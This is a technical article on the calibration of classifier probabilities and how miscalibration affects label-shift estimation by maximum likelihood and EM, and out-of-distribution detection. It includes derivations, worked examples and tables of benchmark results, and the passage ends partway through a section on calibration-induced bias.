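# How the calibration of predicted probabilities affects label-shift estimation and out-of-distribution detection

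## What calibration is, and two tasks that rely on predicted probabilities

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a list of symptoms, and gives a probability to each class the input might belong to. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if a spam filter is calibrated, 70% of the emails it gives a 70% chance of being spam are spam. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts (53%) that gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain, so those forecasts were a little low.

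People often feed predicted probabilities into a second procedure. Label-shift estimation uses them to estimate how class proportions have changed since training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses them to flag inputs unlike anything in the training data. Errors in the probabilities can affect the output of either procedure, but in different ways and to different degrees.

### From logits to probabilities

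The last layer of a neural-network classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ real numbers, the logits, one for each class. A larger logit means stronger evidence for its class, but logits can be negative and have no fixed sum. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Softmax guarantees that the probabilities are positive and add up to one, but it doesn't guarantee that predictions made with a confidence of 0.67 are right about two times in three, which has to be checked on labelled data.

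### Three definitions of calibration

Calibration has one definition for two classes but several for three or more, and papers do not always specify which one they use.

Top-label calibration concerns the predicted class alone. If $\hat Y$ is the predicted class and $\hat P$ the probability given to it, the condition is

$$P(Y = \hat Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used this definition, and most calibration figures published since then refer to it. (Silva Filho and colleagues call it confidence calibration.)

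Classwise calibration makes the same demand of every class separately. Among inputs that receive probability $s$ for class $i$, a fraction $s$ must belong to class $i$, whether or not $i$ is the top class. Canonical calibration conditions on the entire probability vector:

$$P(Y = i \mid f(X) = \mathbf{s}) = s_i \quad \text{for every class } i.$$

Canonical calibration implies the other two. The reverse fails, and Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, give a three-class example. Their classifier outputs six probability vectors equally often. Each row below is one vector, with the true frequency of each class in brackets after its predicted probability:

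| Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 0.1 (0) | 0.6 (0.7) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 0.3 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 0.3 (0.4) | 0.6 (0.5) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| 0.6 (0.7) | 0.1 (0) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 0.6 (0.5) | 0.3 (0.4) | 0.1 (0.1) |

The confidence is 0.6 in every row. The true frequencies of the top class are 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, which average 0.6, so the classifier is top-label calibrated. It is also classwise calibrated. For instance, class 1 receives probability 0.1 in the first two rows, and its true frequencies there are 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1. However, none of the six vectors is correct. For example, an input with the vector (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) never belongs to class 1. These errors cancel when we average over rows, but canonical calibration requires each vector to match the true class frequencies for the inputs that receive it.

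A top-label calibration check covers only the probability of the predicted class. Whether that is enough depends on how the predictions are used. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose classifier assigns a 90% probability to the road being clear. The remaining 10% might all go to "person" or all to "animal". A top-label check treats these two outputs as the same, though the car should perhaps respond to them differently.

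Classwise calibration does not guarantee top-label calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a classwise-calibrated example of 40 instances in which the 20 instances with confidence 0.4 have an accuracy of 0.35.

Canonical calibration is also very hard to verify. Checking it directly requires many inputs for each probability vector, or at least for each small region of vectors, and the number of regions grows rapidly with the number of classes. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 possible vectors for two classes, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that distinguishing a canonically calibrated classifier from one that is far from canonically calibrated takes a number of samples exponential in the number of classes. People therefore measure weaker forms of calibration.

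### Measuring miscalibration, and repairing it

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ labelled predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

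An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average across bins. In its usual form, ECE uses only the top label's probability, so it is exactly zero for the classifier in the table above. A measure of canonical error does detect that classifier's miscalibration. Garg, Wu and colleagues, in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, use the average squared distance between the predicted vector and the true frequencies, which is 0.02 in this case. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Wide bins let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel, narrow bins can contain too few inputs to estimate accuracy, and bins of equal width give different results from bins with equal numbers of inputs. Because ECE takes absolute differences, it also doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

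Negative log-likelihood (NLL) needs no bins. It is the average of minus the log probability that the classifier gave to the true class:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The NLL on a single input depends only on the probability predicted for the true class, but the average over many inputs depends on the whole vector. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2, 0). Predicting (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) instead gives the same NLL on inputs of class 1 but a higher NLL on the fifth of inputs that belong to class 2. Only the true conditional probabilities minimize the expected NLL.

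NLL does not measure calibration separately. Silva Filho and colleagues split it into calibration loss, which comes from the mismatch between probabilities and frequencies, and refinement loss, which comes from giving the same vector to inputs of different classes. In their worked example, a classifier gives (0.9, 0.1, 0) to four inputs, three from class 1 and one from class 2. It gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to six more, one from class 1, three from class 2 and two from class 3. The NLL is 1.12. Replacing each vector with the frequencies observed for it, (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), lowers the NLL to 0.83. The difference of 0.29 is calibration loss. The remaining 0.83 is refinement loss, which no remapping of the vectors can remove.

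A model can therefore have a lower NLL than another and still be worse calibrated. Comparing one model before and after recalibration is safer. If the correction maps different probability vectors to different vectors, refinement loss doesn't change, and any fall in NLL is a fall in calibration loss across the whole vector. This is partly why it matters that NLL predicts label-shift performance better than ECE does. NLL also has a practical weakness, because a few inputs whose true class received almost no probability can dominate it, and a single input whose true class received zero probability makes it infinite.

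Temperature scaling is the standard repair. It divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature above 1 softens every prediction, and one below 1 sharpens it. Temperature scaling uses the $T$ that minimises NLL on held-out labelled data and leaves the network unchanged. The largest logit remains the largest, so accuracy does not change.

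Temperature scaling adjusts every prediction with the same single number, so it cannot fix a model that overstates one class and understates another. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier and constant for each class. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar et al., 2019) cites work in which temperature scaling beat vector scaling on top-label calibration but did worse on a per-class measure. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) examines systematic bias, the gap between a class's average predicted probability and its true frequency. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, temperature scaling left significantly more of this bias than bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS), which adds a constant for each class.

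### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose 70% of the source data belong to class 1, 20% to class 2 and 10% to class 3, and a classifier outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for every input. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, point out that such a classifier is canonically calibrated. Its predicted probabilities equal the class frequencies among the inputs that receive them, so its ECE is zero. However, it is useless for classification because it does not distinguish between inputs. Its NLL of 0.80 is entirely refinement loss.

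Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that a classifier is calibrated if it outputs the true class probabilities given the value of some function of the input, however much detail that function discards. The result is the constant classifier if the function discards everything, and the ideal classifier, which outputs the true probabilities for each individual input, if it discards nothing. Many other classifiers fall between these two, all perfectly calibrated, but they differ greatly in how well they separate inputs.

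A classifier can also separate classes perfectly without being calibrated. For example, with two equally common classes, a classifier might give every positive input a probability of 0.52 of being positive and every negative input 0.51. These probabilities are badly calibrated, since none of the inputs at 0.51 is positive, but they rank every positive input above every negative one, so a threshold of 0.515 makes no mistakes.

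### Label shift

Call the distribution on which people trained and calibrated a classifier the source, with probabilities $p_s$, and the distribution on which they use it the target, with probabilities $p_t$. Label shift is the assumption that class proportions may change between the two while the inputs within each class keep the same distribution:

$$p_s(x \mid y) = p_t(x \mid y), \qquad p_s(y) \neq p_t(y)$$

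Alexandari and colleagues illustrate label shift with a disease outbreak, in which more people fall ill but the illness produces the same symptoms as before. The label-shift assumption suits problems in which the class causes the features, as diseases cause symptoms. In covariate shift, the opposite case, the mix of inputs changes while the probability of each class given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays fixed.

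The task is to estimate the shift weights $w(y) = p_t(y)/p_s(y)$ from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. As a hypothetical example, suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a symptom appears in 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. A person with the symptom then has a 7.5% chance of being ill. If an outbreak raises the rate of illness to 10%, that chance rises to 47%. A clinic that doesn't know the new rate might try to infer it from its patients. Counting everyone with the symptom as ill would give 17% instead of the true 10%, because some healthy people also have the symptom. Averaging the old probabilities would give about 1.5%, because they are based on the old 1% rate.

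The old probabilities in this example were perfectly calibrated on the source but are badly wrong on the target. Calibration is relative to a particular distribution, and a classifier is unlikely to stay calibrated when the distribution changes (Moreo, 2025, *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*). A label-shift estimator therefore has to infer properties of the target from probabilities or predictions whose behaviour on the source is known.

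### Out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from outside the source distribution, often from a class that never appeared in training. A classifier trained on cats and dogs will divide its probability between "cat" and "dog" even when the picture shows a truck, because softmax probabilities over the training classes must sum to one. Detecting OOD inputs from these probabilities relies on the classifier being less confident on such inputs.

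Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, scored each input by its maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest entry of the probability vector, and treated low-scoring inputs as OOD. They also reported the average confidence on wrongly classified and OOD inputs, and called softmax probability "a misleading confidence proxy when viewed in isolation". An input's MSP can be a misleading measure of confidence even when comparing MSPs across inputs is useful.

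Evaluations of OOD detection mostly use two measures. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting one half. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The constant classifier described earlier gives every input the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

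The other measure is the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR95). *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the procedure, which is to find the threshold that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass and then report the share of OOD inputs that also pass it. An FPR95 of 40% means that when the detector wrongly rejects 5% of in-distribution inputs, it still accepts 40% of OOD inputs.

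Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. FPR95 uses a threshold, but this is set from the scores themselves, so squaring every score would shift the threshold to match and leave the result unchanged. A system that rejects any input scoring below a fixed threshold of 0.9 depends on the values of the scores, so squaring them would change which inputs it rejects. Unlike squaring, temperature scaling can reorder inputs, because it uses all the logits.

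### How well calibrated are current models?

Guo and colleagues made calibration a mainstream concern in 2017 by showing that the neural networks of the time were overconfident. ECE was typically between 4 and 10% across their image and text classifiers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for a much older five-layer design. The deeper network was more accurate, but it was overconfident. Their explanation is that a large network can still lower its training NLL by raising its confidence after it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. Temperature scaling reduced the deeper network's ECE to 1.3%.

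Minderer and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that newer families of image models, including vision transformers, were better calibrated than their predecessors. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then found that several later models are underconfident. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the ConvNeXt network had an accuracy of 86.2% but was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.094. An older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

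The direction of the calibration error depends on the model, but temperature scaling still removes most of the top-label error on source data. It does not always help on other data. On heavily corrupted images, it raised the ECE of another recent model, EVA, by 0.034. In medical imaging, *MVC-Bench* (2026) reports average uncorrected ECEs of 4.4% and 5.8% for two classifiers of diabetic eye disease built on the vision-language model CLIP, about the level Guo and colleagues saw.

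Recent work on language models instead mostly measures the confidence a model states in words when asked. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and above 0.4 for several other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The best model scored 0.103 and the worst 0.367, and five did worse than the 0.1875 a model would get by guessing at random and saying "25%" each time. Like NLL, the Brier score splits into calibration and refinement, so some of that spread reflects how well the models separate their right answers from their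 wrong ones.

A November 2026 experiment shows the difference between the two properties. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. After exclusions, 87 remained. The average stated probability was 0.617, but the model solved only nine, or 10.3%. Nearly half the problems fell in the lowest probability band, where the average forecast was 0.525 and the success rate was 0.048. That band contributes 0.23 of the total ECE of 0.513.

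Yet the AUROC was 0.714, meaning that problems the model solved had usually received higher probabilities than those it did not. The 17 problems with forecasts of 0.75 or more included four of the nine successes. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes and some shared a proof strategy. A mathematician could still have made good use of these forecasts to choose which problems to give the model, but would have expected it to solve about 54 problems instead of nine.

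For each task, the question is what it requires of the classifier. A label-shift estimator may need the entire probability vector to be right, or only the average probability for each class, or merely a classifier that separates the classes and makes errors at known rates. An OOD detector may need confidence to be a true probability, or only to rank inputs correctly.

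## Estimating new class proportions by maximum likelihood

Maximum-likelihood label-shift estimation (MLLS) chooses the target class proportions that make the unlabelled target data most likely. It uses the full probability vector the classifier outputs for each target input and needs no retraining. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) introduced the procedure in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. In *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* (2022), Saerens and Decaestecker recall that it came out of work on satellite images. They wanted to assign every pixel to one of 11 types of land cover, such as forest or road, but the proportions of these types varied from map to map, so a classifier trained on one map did not suit another.

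### From Bayes' rule to a likelihood

Suppose there are $N$ target inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ without labels, and let $q(y)$ be a candidate for the target proportion of class $y$. The probability of an input is a mixture over the classes it might have come from:

$$p_q(x_i) = \sum_{y} p_t(x_i \mid y)\, q(y)$$

The difficulty is $p_t(x \mid y)$, the distribution of inputs within a class. For photographs, this would be the probability of every possible picture of a cat, which nobody can write down. The label-shift assumption allows us to replace it with the source distribution $p_s(x \mid y)$, and Bayes' rule turns that into quantities a classifier can supply:

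$$p_t(x \mid y) = p_s(x \mid y) = \frac{p_s(y \mid x)\, p_s(x)}{p_s(y)}$$

The factor $p_s(x)$ is the same for every class, so it comes out of the sum and has no effect on which $q$ is best. Taking logarithms and dropping it leaves

$$\ell(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{y} \frac{p_s(y \mid x_i)}{p_s(y)}\, q(y)$$

Maximizing the likelihood does not require a model of the inputs, because the ratio $p_s(y \mid x)/p_s(y)$ replaces it. A ratio of 3 means that $x$ is three times as common within class $y$ as in the source overall.

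MLLS assumes calibrated probabilities because it replaces the unknown $p_s(y \mid x)$ with the classifier's output $f(x)$. If those outputs are miscalibrated, the estimate can be biased. Garg and colleagues show that canonical calibration is enough, even if $f(x)$ differs from the true probabilities for individual inputs, because we can treat the output vector as the observation. If the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so does the distribution of outputs within each class, and the derivation above still holds with $f(x)$ in place of $x$. The derivation then uses the source class frequencies among inputs with a given output vector, which equal that vector under canonical calibration. Top-label calibration doesn't guarantee this for every entry, and the sum uses all of them.

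### The EM updates

If we knew the labels of the target inputs, the maximum-likelihood estimate would simply be the fraction in each class. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for problems with missing data, replaces the unknown labels with probabilities and counts those instead. Saerens and colleagues start from the source proportions:

$$q^{(0)}(y) = p_s(y)$$

The E-step computes the probability of each class for each target input, as if the current estimate were correct:

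$$r_i^{(t)}(y) = \frac{\dfrac{q^{(t)}(y)}{p_s(y)}\, p_s(y \mid x_i)}{\sum_{j} \dfrac{q^{(t)}(j)}{p_s(j)}\, p_s(j \mid x_i)}$$

The numerator multiplies the classifier's probability by the current estimate of the shift weight, and the denominator makes the results add up to one. (The same formula corrects individual predictions once the proportions are known.) The M-step averages these probabilities over the target inputs to get the next estimate:

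$$q^{(t+1)}(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^{(t)}(y)$$

The two steps repeat until the estimate stops changing. With $K$ classes, each iteration takes time proportional to $K \times N$, whatever the size of each input. For 50,000 photographs and 1,000 classes, each iteration processes 50 million probabilities, but the neural network runs only once per photograph.

Saerens and colleagues set $p_s(y)$ by counting source labels, while Alexandari and colleagues average the classifier's predictions over held-out source data. The two methods agree, apart from sampling error, if the probabilities are calibrated. If the probabilities are systematically biased, the choice matters even when there is no shift. All the weights equal 1 at the start, so the first M-step returns the average prediction, and EM leaves its starting estimate unchanged only if that estimate is also the average prediction.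 Alexandari and colleagues therefore recommend the average prediction.

### A worked example

Suppose half the source inputs are positive. A signal appears in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, and the classifier assigns the positive class a probability of 0.8 when the signal is present and 0.2 when it is absent. These outputs are calibrated on the source, where 80% of inputs with the signal and 20% of those without it are positive.

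In the target, only 10% of inputs are positive. The signal appears in 26% of inputs: 8% that are positive and 18% that are negative. Counting every input with the signal as positive therefore gives an estimate of 26%. Averaging the outputs gives an even worse estimate, $0.26 \times 0.8 + 0.74 \times 0.2 = 35.6\%$, because the outputs still reflect the source proportions.

EM's first iteration also gives that average, but EM then recomputes the probabilities using the new estimate. With an estimate of 0.356, the probability of being positive falls from 0.8 to 0.689 for inputs with the signal and from 0.2 to 0.121 for those without it. Averaging over all inputs gives 0.269. The table shows the first four iterations and the point of convergence. Its last column is $\ell(q)/N$, the average log-likelihood at the current estimate.

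| Current estimate | P(positive), signal | P(positive), no signal | Next estimate | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.356 | 0 |
| 0.356 | 0.689 | 0.121 | 0.269 | 0.069 |
| 0.269 | 0.595 | 0.084 | 0.217 | 0.097 |
| 0.217 | 0.526 | 0.065 | 0.185 | 0.108 |
| 0.100 | 0.308 | 0.027 | 0.100 | 0.120 |

When the estimate is 0.1, the probabilities also average to 0.1, so the estimate stops changing at the correct value. EM takes about 25 iterations to get within 0.001 of this value because each label is so uncertain given the signal. If the outputs were all 0 or 1, reweighting would not change them and EM would finish in one iteration.

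With only two classes, we can also maximise the likelihood directly. If $q$ is the proportion of positives, the average log-likelihood is

$$0.26 \log(0.4 + 1.2q) + 0.74 \log(1.6 - 1.2q)$$

and its derivative is zero at $q = 0.1$.

### Why EM reaches the global maximum

EM never lowers the likelihood, and for this problem any local maximum it reaches is also global, because $\ell(q)$ is a concave function on a convex set. Each logarithm in $\ell(q)$ is applied to a linear function of $q$ whose coefficients come from the classifier. The logarithm of a linear function is concave, and so is a sum of concave functions. The possible values of $q$ (non-negative numbers adding up to one) form a convex set. In general, EM can stop at a local maximum that isn't global. Saerens and colleagues warned of this in 2002, although they had not seen it happen in their simulations.

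Alexandari and colleagues proved that the likelihood is concave and that EM converges to a global maximum. Each E-step defines a lower bound that equals the likelihood at the current estimate, and the M-step maximises that bound, so the likelihood can't decrease. They also show that the likelihood is bounded above as long as every class has a non-zero source proportion. Saerens and Decaestecker credit du Plessis and colleagues with showing concavity in 2014. Because the likelihood is concave, any standard convex optimiser can replace EM, and may be faster.

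The starting point still matters if it sets a class's proportion to exactly zero. The E-step multiplies by that proportion, so the estimate stays at zero, as it would in the worked example if EM started at 0. Starting from the source proportions avoids this because they are all positive.

Concavity also doesn't guarantee a single maximum. The constant classifier from earlier outputs the source proportions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for every input, so every ratio $p_s(y \mid x)/p_s(y)$ is 1, the sum inside the logarithm is 1 for any $q$, and the likelihood is flat. EM stays at the source proportions however much the target has changed, even though the classifier is canonically calibrated. Garg and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true shift weights as the target sample grows if the classifier is canonically calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. The confusion matrix records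 how often the classifier predicts each class for inputs of each true class. It is invertible, roughly, when no class's pattern of predictions is a mixture of the other classes' patterns. MLLS therefore needs a classifier that is calibrated and can also tell the classes apart.

### The original experiments

Saerens and colleagues tested the procedure on Ringnorm, an artificial dataset with two classes and 20 features. They trained a small neural network on 500 inputs from each class and applied it to test sets of 1,000 inputs with different class proportions. When the true proportion of the first class was 10%, the estimates averaged 14.7% over ten runs. For true proportions of 20%, 50% and 90%, they averaged 21.4%, 49.2% and 85.6%. A confusion-matrix estimator was less accurate at the extremes. It gave 18.1% when the true proportion was 10% and 80.9% when it was 90%.

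The estimates lean towards 50%, the proportion in the training data. Saerens and colleagues attribute this bias to the network. Stopping EM too early would have a similar effect, but they report that five iterations were always enough.

Saerens and colleagues then cut the network's training set from 1,000 inputs to 100 to make it worse. Because Ringnorm is artificial, they could compare the network's outputs with the true probabilities. The average gap between them rose from 0.107 to 0.202, yet the estimate of a class proportion that was truly 20% rose only from 22.0% to 24.9%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much miscalibration MLLS tolerates. This gap is not the same as miscalibration, which they did not measure separately.

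On three medical datasets, with 50 training cases from each class and a true proportion of 20%, the average estimates were 24.8% for diabetes, 18.0% for breast cancer and 24.6% for liver disorders.

The likelihood can also be used to test whether the class proportions have changed. If they have not, twice the gain in log-likelihood over the source proportions approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K - 1$ degrees of freedom. In the worked example, 26 of 100 target inputs show the signal, and the statistic is $2 \times 100 \times 0.120 = 24$, far above the 1% threshold of 6.6. On Ringnorm, the test detected every shift in all ten runs and raised no false alarms when the proportions were unchanged.

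More than twenty years later, MLLS is still a standard baseline. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, treat it as the state of the art and propose a faster alternative, LEIP. LEIP counts the predicted classes of the most confident inputs, then works down through the rest, correcting each prediction with the proportions counted so far. It outperformed EM on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, but it assumes that the most confident predictions are nearly all correct. That assumption fails in the worked example, where every prediction has a confidence of 0.8. LEIP would start with the raw count of 26%. At that proportion, an input with the signal still has a 58% chance of being positive, so LEIP would keep counting such inputs as positive and return 26%.

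### Small samples, many classes and priors

The worked example assumed that exactly 26% of target inputs show the signal, but in a real sample the fraction varies. If a fraction $s$ of the sample shows the signal, the maximum-likelihood estimate is $(s - 0.2)/0.6$, or zero if $s$ is below 0.2. With 100 inputs, $s$ has a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.6 increases this to 7.3 points in the estimate, which is large when the true value is 10%. In about one sample in ten, 20 or fewer inputs show the signal, so the estimate is zero.

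Saerens and colleagues found that the size of the target sample made little difference on Ringnorm, even down to 100 inputs. But they report averages over ten runs, which show bias but hide most of the scatter between runs that affects an estimate from a single target sample.

More classes make the problem worse. If 12,500 target images are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, each class has 12 or 13, so even proportions estimated by counting the true labels would typically be off by more than a quarter for each class. Shift weights magnify the error for classes that are rare in the source. If a class makes up 0.01% of the source, overestimating its target proportion by 0.1 percentage points adds 10 to its weight. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, 2022) has a related problem because it estimates proportions for every combination of a class and another attribute, which can make the number of labels large.

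A common remedy is to put a prior on the proportions. Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues (2024), in *Label Shift Estimation for Class-Imbalance Problem*, use a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over sets of proportions with one parameter $\alpha_y$ for each class. Their method, maximum a posteriori label shift (MAPLS), finds the proportions with the highest probability given both the prior and the data. The E-step is unchanged, and the M-step becomes

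$$q^{(t+1)}(y) = \frac{\sum_i r_i^{(t)}(y) + \alpha_y - 1}{N + \sum_j (\alpha_j - 1)}$$

This amounts to adding $\alpha_y - 1$ imaginary inputs of class $y$ to the count. Setting every $\alpha_y$ to 1 gives back MLLS. When every $\alpha_y$ is greater than 1, no class can get stuck at zero, and Ye and colleagues prove that the maximum is unique. If the parameters are all equal, the M-step is a weighted average of the MLLS update and the uniform distribution:

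$$q^{(t+1)}(y) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i^{(t)}(y) + (1 - \lambda)\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

A prior reduces scatter but adds bias, and the bias can be larger than one would expect from $\lambda$. In the worked example, setting $\lambda = 0.9$ moves the estimate from 0.10 to about 0.215. With 100 target inputs, this is equivalent to adding only 11 imaginary ones. Each imaginary input has more influence than a real one because its label is known, while the real labels are uncertain. If the parameters $\alpha_y$ stay fixed, $\lambda$ approaches 1 as the sample grows and the bias disappears.

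Ye and colleagues choose $\lambda$ from the data. They run MLLS first, then give the prior more weight mainly when the source classes are very unequal or the first estimate is already close to uniform. They compared the methods on ImageNet and on ImageNet-LT, a version whose training data have a few common classes and many rare ones. The table gives the average squared error in the shift weights. Target imbalance is the size of the largest target class divided by the size of the smallest. Both methods used source proportions calculated from labels.

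| Training data | Target imbalance | MLLS | MAPLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50 | 0.121 | 0.124 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 0.077 | 0.048 |
| ImageNet-LT | 50 | 36.1 | 20.3 |
| ImageNet-LT | 2 | 24.4 | 2.6 |

With balanced training data, the prior made the estimate slightly worse at an imbalance of 50 but improved it at 25 and below. The gain grew as the target approached a uniform distribution, which the prior favours. With unequal training data, the prior helped at every imbalance tested, but far more when the target was nearly uniform. Some of MAPLS's advantage therefore comes from test targets that suit its prior, and a target with a few dominant classes would benefit less.

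Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, object that MAPLS uses the same parameter for every class and sets it by a rule of thumb. Their method, FMAPLS, learns a separate parameter for each class along with the proportions. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, its estimates had up to 40% lower Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true proportions than those of the best earlier methods. An online version updates the estimate after each new input, in time proportional to $K$ instead of $K \times N$. Its improvement was smaller, at up to 12%.

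## How miscalibration biases the maximum-likelihood estimate

MLLS treats the classifier's outputs as the true source probabilities, so errors in the outputs carry over to the estimated class proportions. In the simplest case, overconfidence or underconfidence biases the estimate only when the class proportions have shifted. A classifier that gives one class too much probability on average can make MLLS estimate a shift when there is none.

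### Overconfidence and underconfidence

In the example from the previous section, half the source inputs are positive, and a signal appears in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. A calibrated classifier therefore outputs 0.8 with the signal and 0.2 without it. In the target, 10% of inputs are positive and 26% show the signal.

Now suppose the classifier outputs $c$ with the signal and $1-c$ without it. MLLS then fits the target as though the signal appeared in a fraction $c$ of positives and $1-c$ of negatives. The estimate $\hat q$ is the proportion of positives that would produce the observed 26%:

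$$c\,\hat q + (1-c)(1-\hat q) = 0.26, \qquad \hat q = \frac{0.26-(1-c)}{2c-1}$$

An overconfident classifier with $c = 0.95$ gives an estimate of 23.3%. With $c = 0.7$, the formula gives −10%, because that value implies that at least 30% of inputs show the signal whatever the class proportions, but only 26% do. The likelihood is then highest at the lower edge of the allowed range, so the estimate is zero. The table shows the estimates for three true proportions.

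| Output with signal, $c$ | True proportion 10% | True proportion 30% | True proportion 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 38% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50% |
| 0.8 (calibrated) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

If the true proportion is $q$, the signal appears in $0.2 + 0.6q$ of target inputs, and the error before any clipping at zero is

$$\hat q - q = \frac{(c-0.8)(1-2q)}{2c-1}$$

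The factor $c - 0.8$ is the miscalibration. The factor $1-2q$ is zero when the target classes are equally common, as they are in the source, and grows in magnitude with the shift. Testing the estimator on held-out source data would therefore not reveal the bias, whatever the value of $c$. Detecting it requires shifted data, which one can make by resampling labelled source data to new class proportions.

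Garg and colleagues derive the same formula for inputs from two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, and a classifier that reports only which side of the midpoint an input falls on. Their version is four times larger because it sums the errors in both shift weights, each of which is twice the error in the proportion. If the class proportions have changed, a classifier of this type must be calibrated for the estimate to be correct.

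Underconfidence biases the estimate more than overconfidence of the same size because it makes the denominator $2c-1$ smaller. For example, squaring the calibrated outputs 0.8 and 0.2 and rescaling them to add up to one gives overconfident outputs of 0.94 and 0.06. Taking square roots instead of squaring gives underconfident outputs of 0.67 and 0.33. Both pairs have a calibration error of about 0.14. If 30% of target inputs are positive, the overconfident outputs lead to an estimate of 36% and the underconfident ones to 14%.

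*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) applied these two distortions to simulated calibrated probabilities before running EM, and also tested a version with a bias towards some labels. The table gives the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the estimated and true proportions, averaged over 200 random targets. Without correction for the shift, the distance was 0.355 for 150 classes and 0.283 for three.

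| Outputs | ECE, 150 classes | Distance, 150 classes | ECE, 3 classes | Distance, 3 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.010 | 0.069 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Overconfident (squared) | 0.058 | 0.069 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| Underconfident (square root) | 0.152 | 0.093 | 0.063 | 0.025 |
| Label bias | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

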